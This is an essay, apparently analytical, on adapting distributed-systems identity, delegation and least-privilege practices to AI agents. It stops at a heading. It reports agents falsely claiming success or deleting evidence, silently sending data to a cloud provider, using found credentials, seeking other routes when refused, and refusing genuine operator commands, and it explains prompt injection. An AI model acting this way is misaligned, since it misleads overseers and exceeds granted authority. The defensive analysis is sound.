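# Distributed-systems practices for access control, observability and reliability, and how far they carry over to AI agents

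## What distributed systems assume about their components, and how AI agents differ

A distributed system is a set of programs on separate computers that work together by sending messages over a network. Most large online services are built this way. When a customer buys something from a web shop, one program checks the stock, another charges the card and another books the delivery, each on its own machines. Engineers call such a program a microservice if it is small enough for one team to build and release without waiting for other teams. A microservice accepts a fixed list of requests from other programs, called its API. Operators usually run several identical copies of each microservice so that the shop keeps working if one copy fails.

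Networks lose and delay messages, and machines crash. Over several decades, engineers have developed practices for coping with this: rules about what each program may do (access control), records that help people work out what happened (observability), and ways to keep a service running when parts of it fail (reliability). AI agents now run on the same machines and call the same services. An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result, until it stops or is stopped. Whether the established practices work for agents depends on what those practices assume about the programs they govern.

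### How an agent works

Suppose a web shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can read support tickets, look up orders, issue refunds through a payment service, and email customers. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken.

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles one long text. It contains the shop's standing instructions, the ticket, and a description of each tool that the model may ask for.
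2. The model takes in this text and generates more text. Part of the new text may be a tool call, meaning a request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as an order lookup with the order number filled in.
3. The harness parses the request, runs the lookup against the order database and adds the result to the text.
4. The harness sends the longer text back to the model, which may now ask for a refund of $40, then for an email, and finally write that the ticket is closed. The harness can also end the run itself when it hits a limit on steps or cost.

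The model has no direct contact with the payment service. Anthropic's *Class* page, a reference for programmers who call the company's models, describes the same arrangement. For tools on the developer's side, the model returns a block with a tool name and an input, and the developer's program runs the tool and sends back the result. A developer can therefore check the model's request before the tool runs.

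Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write one round of this loop as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

where $S_r$ is everything the agent has available at round $r$, $Y_r$ is the text that the model generates, $A_r$ is the action that the harness parses out of it, and $O_r$ is the result that comes back. The result depends on the action and also on the state of the outside world at that moment, such as the contents of the order database. Inside each round there is a smaller loop, since the model produces its text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A different token early on can become a different tool call, which brings back a different result, and from there two runs of the same agent may have little in common.

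### Five assumptions inside the word "deterministic"

Distributed systems are unpredictable as a whole, and engineers know it. Two messages can arrive in the opposite order from the one in which they were sent. A payment request can time out and leave the sender unsure whether the card was charged. People often contrast distributed systems with agents by saying that only agents are nondeterministic, which is wrong about distributed systems.

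Many distributed-systems practices assume that each component follows fixed code. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, call this "outcome determinism". Developers write a program to give the same output for the same input, and they treat variation from scheduling and networks as a problem to eliminate or control. The word "determinism" covers at least five separate assumptions, and a component can violate one without violating the others.

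1. The same input gives the same behaviour. Tests depend on this, and so does the habit of reproducing a failure in order to find its cause. Ordinary software breaks it whenever a program reads the clock, queries live data, or runs parallel threads that finish in varying order. Engineers usually regard the result as a bug or fence it off. In an agent, variation is part of normal operation.

2. Engineers know the possible calls before deployment. They can read a service's code, list the other services that it contacts, and grant permission for those alone. Plugins break this assumption, as do reporting tools in which users write their own database queries. The refund agent is a mild case, because it has only four tools, although the order and the arguments depend on the ticket. An agent with a web browser or a command line has no useful list at all. Steinder and Franke give the example of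 an agent that takes "clean up old records" as permission for a bulk deletion and calls the deletion tool with a wildcard.

3. Data cannot become instructions. Ordinary software has broken this one for as long as websites have had databases: in an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a form field and a careless program runs it. The cure is to send the command and the customer's text to the database separately, so that the database never parses the text as a command. A language model gets the shop's instructions, the ticket and the tool results in one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that format guarantees an equivalent separation. Prompt injection, which is text in the data that the model treats as an instruction, exploits exactly this.

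4. Status reports are truthful, and failures take known forms. A service crashes, times out or returns an error code, and monitoring software reacts. Ordinary services break the assumption when they report success while serving stale data, and distributed-systems theory has long had a name, the Byzantine fault, for a component that gives arbitrary or conflicting answers. Most commercial systems accept that risk because defending against it is expensive. An agent makes the risk routine. The refund agent can return a perfectly well-formed reply stating that it has paid a refund when it never called the payment service.

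5. Separate copies fail independently. This is the reason for running several. It is also the assumption that ordinary software breaks most often, since every copy contains the same bugs and one bad configuration file can take them all down together. Copies of the refund agent share a model as well as code, so a ticket that misleads one of them will probably mislead the rest.

Earlier components have also violated each of these assumptions, and engineers have some defence against each violation. Agents differ most on the separation of data from instructions, because the standard defence relies on a boundary that the model's input does not have. They probably differ least on the independence of copies, which careful operators never fully believed in.

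### Why turning off the sampling does not give repeatable output

The repeatability assumption looks like the easy one to restore, because part of the variation comes from a setting. At each step the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

It then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. $T$ is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give an invented support case with four possible first moves. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a question and 0.019 for denying the request. With the same scores, most customers would get a lookup and about one in fifty would get a denial. At temperature 0.5, the probability of a lookup rises to 0.869. At temperature 0, the software skips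 the draw and always takes the highest-scoring token, which should make the output repeatable.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large open model answered the same request to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 answers included 80 distinct versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

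This happens because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. These differences shift the scores very slightly, and where two tokens are nearly level, this can change which one scores higher. The server would produce the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests from everyone, but no single user controls what the others send.

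Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by replacing the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The repeatable versions were slower. On a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 42 with the better of two repeatable versions. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative with less overhead, LLM-42, which checks and redoes work only for the requests that need exact repetition. Both are options for someone who runs the model's server.

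Later measurements fit this account fairly well:

- *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested clinical agents on hardware of the kind a hospital could run itself. At temperature 0, twenty identical calls gave identical text as long as the calls ran one at a time. With other traffic on the server, four of twelve test conditions gave more than one text, although the medical order that the agent placed did not change.
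- *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) compared pairs of runs in which small tool-using models received identical prompts at temperature 0. The raw output matched in 100 of 180 pairs. Here the differences did reach behaviour, with some runs losing the format that marks a tool call and others taking a different route to the same tools.
- *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tried the other route to repeatability, which is to keep the random draw but fix the seed that generates it. On a server under the researchers' control, 34 of 34 calls came out the same. Through an outside provider, none of four did. Four is a tiny sample, and the provider may simply have thrown the seed away.

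Customers cannot change the temperature on many current models. Anthropic accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of 205 models offer no working temperature control, including OpenAI's whole GPT-5 family. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) likewise reports that GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 do not accept changes to the temperature. Where customers can set the temperature to 0, Anthropic's *Glossary* warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs, both on the company's own service and through other cloud providers.

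Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents' behaviour varies at ordinary settings by running six models ten times each on 19 office tasks at temperature 1.0, for 1,140 runs in all. The tools were simulated and always gave the same answer to the same call, so any difference between the first calls of two runs had to come from the model. On a scale where 1 means identical, pairs of runs averaged 0.87 for calling the same tools in the same order and 0.69 for the share of argument values they had in common. The final written answers almost never matched word for word. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time.

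Runs were also correct more often on tasks where the tool order stayed stable (90.2%) than on tasks where it varied more (61.2%). Variation in arguments did not predict failure, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That may be true of a search phrase or a capital letter in a name, but it is much less reassuring for the refund agent, which passes the amount of money as an argument. The study also used older models, and no run used a lower temperature, so the exact figures are weak evidence about agents built on current models.

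### What repeatability would leave unsolved

If the shop runs its own model on a server with the batch problem fixed, the same ticket with the same order data produces the same calls every time. An engineer can then reproduce a bad refund, provided that someone also recorded what the tools returned. The recording is needed because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed does not stop a database row from changing or prevent a timeout.

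Making the agent repeatable does not help with the other four assumptions. The shop still cannot list in advance what the agent will do with the next customer's ticket, which nobody has tested. If a ticket containing a planted instruction works once, it will now work every time. If the agent wrongly reports that it has sent an email, it will make the same false report on replay. Copies of the agent also become more alike, so they all make the same mistake on a strange ticket, where random sampling might have led two of them to disagree.

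### Gaps from acting on the world and gaps from randomness

Steinder and Franke, of IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center, sort the problems differently. They compare agents with the programs that operating systems manage and the services that cloud platforms manage, and identify two ways in which those platforms' guarantees stop holding for agents.

Steinder and Franke call the problem of agents acting on the outside world structural, because it exists "whether the application is a rule engine, a script, or an LLM". Some of these actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. No standard platform classifies operations as reversible, compensable or irreversible, or requires extra authority for the irreversible ones. Steinder and Franke also describe two other problems as structural. A message to an agent may carry instructions, and it is difficult to set permissions in advance for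 an agent that finds its own services as it works.

The second kind comes from randomness, or "stochasticity". Nobody can compute how long a run will take in the worst case, because the number of model calls depends on how the run goes. Replaying the same inputs may not reproduce a failure. A platform cannot confirm that an agent has met a goal stated in ordinary language just by comparing the system's state with a specification. Steinder and Franke also include concealment in this category, citing experiments in which agents under pressure fabricated success or deleted evidence.

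Steinder and Franke propose a different remedy for each kind of gap. For structural gaps, they want to extend known mechanisms, such as compensating transactions, in which a later action offsets an earlier one that cannot be undone. For gaps caused by randomness, they think the field needs new formal foundations.

The distinction is useful, but several items are in the wrong category. Concealed failures and the difficulty of checking goals stated in ordinary language are not products of randomness, since both could occur with a model whose output was perfectly repeatable. Prompt injection is a poor fit for a category defined as independent of the model, because it would not affect a rule engine that never interprets free text. The structural break is also less new than Steinder and Franke suggest. Microservices have charged cards and sent emails for years, and the engineers who run them have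 worked out ways to cope. A better test for each gap is whether it would remain if the model's output were exactly repeatable, and most would.

### What carried over in a network of connected devices

Some evidence comes from a home-automation network that Zhan, Li and colleagues used every day and studied in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026). Three agents, each using a different company's model, ran on a desktop computer, a phone and a small server. They controlled lights, switches and a camera, and coordinated through MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol that many household devices use. In MQTT, a central broker relays every message.

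Many of the failures would have happened with any software. In normal operation, all 100 commands that Zhan and colleagues audited carried complete details of who had sent them and when. But the broker did not enforce this. It accepted a message with no sender, a message with a false sender, a replayed command, and a command sent directly to a safety-critical channel. When the phone lost its wireless connection, it was unreachable for 35.7 seconds, nearly all of it spent re-establishing the network; reconnecting to the broker took about 9 milliseconds. The agents also passed each other copies of task descriptions, which diverged within minutes until the researchers added a shared version-controlled store.

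For these problems, Zhan and colleagues expect existing techniques to transfer directly: signed messages and client certificates, protocols for agreeing on shared state, and faster network switching. They think the trust model does not transfer, because traditional systems assume programmed components with fixed capabilities.

The main example from Zhan and colleagues is an unplanned incident. After the researchers sent a series of forged test messages, the coordinating agent began to treat all traffic on the channel as suspect and refused genuine commands from its operator. It recovered only after receiving a message through a separate chat service. Zhan and colleagues argue that a deterministic system would not have come to distrust its own channel because of what the messages contained. This is slightly too strong, since login systems lock out legitimate users after a run of wrong passwords,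 and attackers have long exploited this. But someone wrote the lockout rule and can look up its threshold, whereas nobody at the testbed had chosen a point at which the agent would stop accepting commands.

Another result concerns whether agents report their status truthfully. When the researchers sent the phone's agent more sensor data than its local model could handle, the agent framework switched to a cloud provider without telling anyone. This sent household data outside the local network, but the agent described the episode only as a "brief glitch". These results all come from one small testbed, and Zhan and colleagues did not evaluate any of the fixes they recommend, so their list of what transfers is an informed judgement that still needs testing.

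### Three positions on what to do

One position is that existing standards should be adapted for AI agents. The case for this is strongest for encrypted connections, message signing and identities for running programs, where it makes little difference whether a model or fixed code decided to send the message. Even Steinder and Franke, who want more than adapted standards, start from current standards for program identity and for exchanging access tokens.

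They hold the second position, which is to keep the existing layers and add new abstractions on top. They propose thirteen, including ones for tool calls, agent memory and failure detection. They judge that existing mechanisms could soon support only two of these, the agent's life cycle and its identity and permissions, and that six need formal theory that does not yet exist. If they are right, anyone deploying agents today will have to work without most of these abstractions for some time.

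The third position is to rely mainly on better models. This has some merit, since a model that seldom misreads a ticket needs less containment, and some models are more consistent than others. In Yagubyan's runs, the similarity of tool order ranged from 0.71 for the least consistent model to 0.92 for the most consistent. Steinder and Franke reply that reliability and safety are properties of the infrastructure, because a model may not follow a limit stated in its prompt, while a platform can enforce it. This is too strong as a general claim, since much of an agent's reliability plainly comes from its model, but their argument is the stronger one for limits that must hold every time. A better model makes a mistaken $4,000 refund less likely, but a payment service that rejects any refund above the price of the order stops it whatever the model generates.

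## Agent identity and delegated authority

A payment service can reject any refund above the price of the order without checking who asked for it. Other rules depend on the requester. If the shop lets its staff refund up to $200 but holds agents to $50, the payment service has to distinguish an employee from an agent, including an agent working for an employee. Ordinary distributed systems do this with certificates that identify the calling program and tokens that identify the person it is working for. Agents can use both with little change. The harder problems are that a certificate gives little indication of what an agent will do, and that authority does not automatically shrink as one agent hands work to another.

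### How a running program proves its identity

Many companies give each program an API key, a long password stored in a configuration file. Anyone who copies the file can pose as the program. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for replacing such keys with certificates that a program obtains after it starts. SPIRE is software that implements the standard.

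1. An operator registers a rule on a central SPIRE server. The rule might allow a program to use the name "refund-agent" if it runs from a particular software image under a particular system account.
2. Each machine runs a helper program, which proves to the server what machine it is on, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed. SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", though it contains no language model.
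3. When the refund agent's harness starts, it asks the helper for an identity and supplies no password. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking, looks up its image and account, and compares them with the registered rules.
4. If a rule matches, the server signs a certificate that ties the name "refund-agent" to a public key, and the harness receives the matching private key. By default the certificate lasts an hour.
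5. The helper fetches a new certificate and key well before the old ones expire.

When the harness connects to the payment service, it presents the certificate and signs fresh data with the private key, so an eavesdropper who records the exchange cannot reuse it.

In *AIP*, Prakash (2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among SPIFFE's production users, but objects that SPIFFE needs dedicated servers and issues certificates too slowly for short-lived agents. An operator can largely avoid these problems by giving the certificate to the long-running program that hosts the sub-agents and using tokens to tell the sub-agents apart.

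### How a program acts for a person

OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, identifies the employee the agent is helping, which the certificate does not. Suppose Maria in customer service opens the ticket about the broken lamp and asks the agent to deal with it.

The support application sends Maria's browser to the company's authorization server with a list of the permissions it requests, which OAuth calls scopes. Maria signs in and approves them there, so the application never handles her password. The server returns a one-time code through the browser, and the application exchanges the code for an access token. The token is usually a short signed record containing Maria's identifier, the permissions, an expiry time, and the audience (the service that may accept it). The application sends the token to the refund agent with Maria's request.

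The refund agent now needs a different token for the next service. Under OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693, an internet standard from 2020), its harness sends the authorization server Maria's token and proof of its own identity, and requests a new token. In the new token, the `sub` field still identifies Maria, and the `act` field identifies the program acting for her. If that program passes the work to another, the next exchange puts the new program in `act` and nests the earlier one inside it.

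For the lamp, the refund agent might hand the payment to a specialised payout sub-agent. The request then involves three tokens:

| Token's audience | `sub` | `act` | Permissions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | Maria | none | Read orders, issue refunds, send email | 30 minutes |
| Payout sub-agent | Maria | Refund agent | Issue refunds | 10 minutes |
| Payment service | Maria | Payout sub-agent, with the refund agent nested inside | Refund up to $40 on this order | 2 minutes |

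An ordinary scope is a fixed label such as "refunds:create", so it can't specify an amount. Expressing the $40 limit requires an extension such as Rich Authorization Requests. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this extension as a response to scopes that were too coarse.

Suppose the harness skips the exchanges and passes Maria's login token all the way down. If the payment service accepts it, the service applies Maria's $200 limit instead of the agents' $50 limit and logs the refund as hers. The payout sub-agent can also read orders and send emails, which its task doesn't require. Anyone who steals the token from it can do the same. An administrator who wants to stop the agent has to lock Maria out as well. According to NIST, giving agents a person's credentials has nonetheless become common because it is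 quick.

In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes that an agent carry a person's identity only when it is doing a task for that person. An agent that sorts every customer's tickets is working for the business, so it should run under its own identity with its own permissions. An agent doing a task for one person should also have its own identity, but attach that person's to each request, so that it can do only what both the agent and the person are allowed to do.

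Sources disagree about whether token exchange preserves the delegation chain. Prakash writes that an exchange yields a new token with no record of the original chain, while Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, write that it keeps this record. RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, permits both outcomes. An authorization server can record the chain in the token's `act` claim, or it can issue a token in which the agent appears as Maria, which the RFC calls impersonation. A company that wants the chain has to configure its server to record it.

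### What carries over, and what a certificate leaves out

Separate identities and short-lived credentials carry over almost unchanged, and agents make them more valuable. An agent reads text from strangers and can send emails containing anything it has read, so the harness should keep credentials out of the model's input. Thakker goes further and recommends a proxy that attaches a short-lived credential to each call after the call leaves the agent. He also warns that a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens, is itself a long-lived secret. If it is stored alongside the agent, the access token's short life gives little protection.

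Binding a token to its holder also helps. A plain access token works for anyone who has it. With an OAuth extension such as DPoP, the caller must also prove that it holds a private key, so a copied token doesn't work without that key. Agents have already used credentials they found. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents set up an unauthorised communication channel during cybersecurity evaluations. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents found working credentials and shared access information.

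The certificate carries over less well. For a payment service written in fixed code, the software image determines nearly everything the program does, and SPIRE can check the image. The refund agent's image contains the harness, but the model may run at another company, the standing instructions may sit in a database, and the list of tools may change daily. Someone could replace all of these without invalidating the certificate. The Kantara Initiative, an identity-industry group, uses the term "identity drift" for a related problem, in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorisation stays the same.

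The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes tying each agent's short-lived identity to verifiable facts about it, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking these at every critical operation. This would detect an edited harness, and also a swapped model where the operator can get a signature for the model. Customers who use a model through a provider's API generally have to trust what the provider tells them about it. A signature also can't cover what the agent reads after the signature is made, such as a support ticket, which may change the agent's behaviour more than a new model would.

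The name on the certificate is also too broad. Ten copies of the refund agent, each working for a different employee, would normally share the name "refund-agent". A service that checks only the certificate cannot distinguish Maria's run from anyone else's, so agents need the token as well.

### Narrowing authority at each step

The permissions in the table shrink from row to row, but RFC 8693 does not require that. A program may request fewer permissions in an exchange, and the server decides what to grant. A server could write a perfect history of Maria, the refund agent and the payout sub-agent while giving all of them the same power. The standard also tells services to base access decisions only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information. If $P_i$ is the set of permitted actions after step $i$, attenuation requires

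$$P_i \subseteq P_{i-1}$$

at every step, and something has to enforce it.

A central token server can do so by refusing any exchange that asks for more than the incoming token allows. The alternative is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Macaroons, which Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash, a function that is easy to compute with the key and infeasible to reverse:

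$$t_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, \mathrm{id}), \qquad t_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(t_{i-1}, c_i)$$

$K$ is a secret that the payment service holds, $\mathrm{id}$ names the token, and $c_i$ is the restriction added at step $i$. Suppose the refund agent holds $t_1$ with the restriction "refunds only". It adds "this order, at most $40", computes $t_2$, and gives the sub-agent $t_2$ and the list of restrictions. The sub-agent can add further restrictions, but it cannot drop the $40 limit, because that would require recovering $t_1$ from $t_2$. The payment service recomputes the sequence from $K$ and compares the result with the token it receives.

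Prakash points out that every service that checks a macaroon this way must hold the secret, and could therefore forge one. Biscuits, a later design, use public-key signatures instead. Each block of restrictions carries a signature and the public key for checking the next block, so a service needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole chain.

Prakash's proposal, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), extends Biscuits with agent names, spending limits, a maximum number of handoffs and a stated purpose for each handoff. In his worked example, a person's system issues a token for search and email with a $5 budget that expires after 30 minutes. An orchestrating agent then adds a block that limits a specialist agent to search and a $1 budget. The search server checks both blocks before it responds.

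AIP adds little computing overhead. Prakash's tokens grew by 340 to 380 bytes per handoff, and checking one with five handoffs took less than a millisecond on a laptop. In ten runs with a live model, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of an average 2.75 seconds. He also made 600 attempts to break the rules, and AIP rejected them all. An ordinary signed token let through two of the six kinds of attack, too many handoffs and a blank purpose field. Ordinary tokens have no handoff limit or purpose field, so this result mostly confirms that AIP adds them. A model can also write anything in the purpose field.

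A budget in an AIP token caps what the token authorises but does not track how much has been spent. A sub-agent with a $40 token could therefore try to send the same refund twice, so the payment service or the harness has to keep a running total.

With a central token server, every handoff needs a network call, and no sub-agent can get a new token while the server is down. But the server can impose limits that the agent did not ask for and keep a list of live tokens. With macaroons and Biscuits, handoffs continue during an outage, but the agent handing on the work has to narrow the token itself. An attacker who controls that agent can make it pass on its full token. So fixed code in the harness should add the restrictions, and the original token should already be narrow.

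The case for holder-narrowed tokens is strongest when delegation crosses company boundaries. If the payout sub-agent belongs to another firm, the shop's authorization server and the firm's must have agreed in advance to trust each other's tokens. A Biscuit, by contrast, needs no shared server or secret, because anyone can check it with the issuer's public key. But a valid signature doesn't show that the issuer may spend money from a particular account, so someone still has to set up that permission with the payment service. Under AIP, the link between a company and its key also depends on control of a web domain, which an attacker may be able to hijack.

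### Ending access in the middle of a task

Revoking a certificate or a token is an established practice, but it often doesn't take effect immediately. Many services check an access token by verifying its signature, without contacting the server that issued it, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. An agent that makes one call every two seconds can make up to 300 more calls on a ten-minute token after someone has withdrawn its access. The service can close this gap by checking with the issuing server on every call, but this adds a network round trip and another dependency. AIP mostly avoids revocation and relies on tokens that last under an hour, though that is still a long time for an agent that can issue refunds.

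Short-lived credentials are a problem for long tasks. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that agents may keep working well after the person who started them has left, and so expects refresh tokens to become more important. Giving the agent a refresh token would conflict with Thakker's advice to keep long-lived secrets away from it. A reasonable compromise is for a separate service to hold the refresh token and check before each renewal that the task is still authorised.

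A sub-agent can keep running after the agent that started it has stopped. Suppose Maria cancels the request and the harness stops the refund agent, but the payout sub-agent is running on a different machine with its own token. The payment service can't tell from the nested `act` field or a chain of Biscuit blocks whether the refund agent is still running. Dantuluri and Sundi built an authorization broker that records which token came from which, so that revoking one also disables its descendants. This handles Maria's cancellation if cancelling triggers the revocation, but a supervisor that crashes can't revoke anything. For that case, engineers can borrow the lease from distributed systems, a grant that expires unless it is renewed regularly. If the refund agent has to renew the sub-agent's permission every minute, the permission expires soon after the refund agent stops.

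When an agent is refused access, it may also look for another way to finish the task, whereas a fixed program returns an error or retries. NIST warns that agents can find orphaned credentials and use them to gain further privileges. Revoking one token therefore achieves little if the agent can still read an old API key in a file.

### Current rules for connecting agents to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Its July 2026 authorization rules apply OAuth to connections over the web (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). The client, which is the program on the agent's side, must state which tool server a token is for. The tool server must reject any token issued for a different recipient and must not pass it on. This rules out the shortcut of sending Maria's login token from one service to the next. The same revision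 requires a client to keep its credentials for each authorization server separate (Model Context Protocol, change list, 2026).

Tabata counts six authorization refinements in the revision and finds no fundamentally new concept among them, which supports the view that existing identity practice transfers. An optional extension lets companies manage access centrally. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation, when a company revokes an employee's access at its identity provider, the employee loses access across all MCP clients at once.

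One of the rules works against narrowing an agent's permissions. When an agent lacks a permission, the tool server can reply with the scopes required, and the client then requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. This keeps the client from losing a permission it will need again. But it also means the refund agent's token can only get broader during a session, even if the agent needed email access for a single message. Where a person must approve each increase, NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" without reading.

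Authorization remains optional in MCP, and many operators have left it out or got it wrong. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 measurement by Zhou and colleagues covering 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet. More than 40% offered tools with no authentication, and all 119 of the OAuth-enabled servers tested had at least one flaw.

MCP also has no standard way to record or narrow a chain of agents. Several drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, address parts of this. Prakash reviewed them as they stood in March 2026:

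- AIMS combines SPIFFE, OAuth and other existing standards, but its security section was still a placeholder.
- A draft for WIMSE, an effort to carry workload identity across systems, ties an agent's identity to its owner's. It covers two parties but not a longer chain.
- Agentic JWT adds fields about agents to ordinary signed tokens, which a holder cannot narrow without obtaining a new one.
- Transaction Tokens for Agents carries the original person's identity through a series of services inside one organisation.

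Prakash found no rule for narrowing authority in transaction tokens, while NIST's August post describes them as a way to help narrow authority as it is passed along. The drafts were still changing, which may explain the difference.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, sees a similar gap between expectation and practice. In a submission to NIST, it said that people and agents expect fine-grained results from an access-management layer whose use and deployment are still maturing. A Foundation group had earlier called for more work on agent identity in an October 2025 white paper.

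### Testing agent frameworks against a hijacked model

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output. A system passes only if the agent still cannot exceed the authority that someone explicitly gave it. They derive eight requirements, including a chain of delegation traceable to a person, authority that narrows at each handoff, tokens bound to their holder, and access decisions made outside the model.

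They then examined what three popular agent frameworks provide by default. For LangGraph, they ran a real workflow with a scripted stand-in for the model and checked whether forbidden tool calls went through. For CrewAI and AutoGen, they read the code that executes tools. None of the three met any of the eight requirements, although none is sold as an authorization system. They also analysed MCP's written rules, which partly cover the requirements, and compared nine standards, none of which met all eight.

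The broker combines existing mechanisms. Each agent has a workload identity, each handoff produces a narrower short-lived token bound to the next agent, and the broker checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated handoffs, a compromised sub-agent that had inherited a broad token could reach all 8,100 possible actions. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and took about 2.6 microseconds per decision. A stolen token did work in one test, where the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity.

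The finding about framework defaults is the most useful, and Dantuluri and Sundi note that a separate audit reached the same conclusion about LangGraph. The broker results are weaker evidence. The average of 1.5 is simply the size of the sub-tasks they handed out, and the test used no live model. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their two tables are inconsistent about MCP, which gets partial credit for revocation in one and none in the other. A broker that enforces the token exactly will still approve a fraudulent $40 refund if the token allows it, which is a version of the confused deputy problem.

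### NIST's project

NIST opened a public consultation on these problems in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes building demonstrations from existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. The initial scope covers agents inside companies, where the operator controls both the agent and the systems it uses, and excludes agents from untrusted outside sources.

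Booth and colleagues ask what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. They also ask how to issue and revoke agents' keys, how to tie an agent's action to a person's approval, and how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need to do. They raise the problem of combined data as well, since an employee may have the right to see each of several records but not the summary that an agent makes from them.

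The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October 2026 NIST followed it with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a set of ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, and then a practice guide with example systems.

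As of November 2026, that work was still ahead. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session on 10 November, described the demonstration project as planned. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre, still listed it as soliciting comments and had yet to offer a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies must now use for AI.)

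## Roles and least privilege when the task is not fixed in advance

Certificates and tokens let the payment service establish that the refund agent is working for Maria, but someone still has to decide what the agent may do. Most companies use roles to decide this for employees, and many give their agents the same roles. A role holds every permission a job might need, so most of those permissions are surplus on any one task. The alternative is to set permissions for each task, which few companies ever managed for people. Recent tests with agents show large security gains from doing this, but some designs also block a lot of legitimate work.

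### Roles, attributes and least privilege

Role-based access control (RBAC), in the form that Ravi Sandhu and colleagues set out in 1996, has a set of users $U$, a set of roles $R$ and a set of permissions $P$. A permission is an operation on a resource, such as issuing a refund on an order. Two relations connect the sets:

$$UA \subseteq U \times R, \qquad PA \subseteq P \times R$$

$UA$ records who holds which role, and $PA$ records which permissions belong to which role. A user $u$ may use a permission $p$ if at least one role links them:

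$$\text{allow}(u,p) \iff \exists r \in R : (u,r) \in UA \ \text{and}\ (p,r) \in PA$$

In the full model, a user can also activate only some of their roles for a session. RBAC is popular because it is easy to administer. A new employee needs one new entry in $UA$, and one change to $PA$ updates everyone in the role.

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) replaces the lookup with a rule that checks attributes of the subject, the object, the action and the environment (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026). The shop could write a rule that allows a refund only if the agent's current ticket concerns that order and the amount is no more than the order's price. Roles alone would require a separate role for every ticket. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) argues that ABAC treats each access separately, so it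 can't limit the combined effect of many permitted accesses. An administrator can partly address this by storing a running total as an attribute.

Neither model includes a rule for how much access to grant. That rule comes from the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975: every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error.

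Organisations have rarely followed least privilege closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Those workflows are ordinary scripts, so the problem is older than agents and doesn't depend on a language model.

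### The excess on a single ticket

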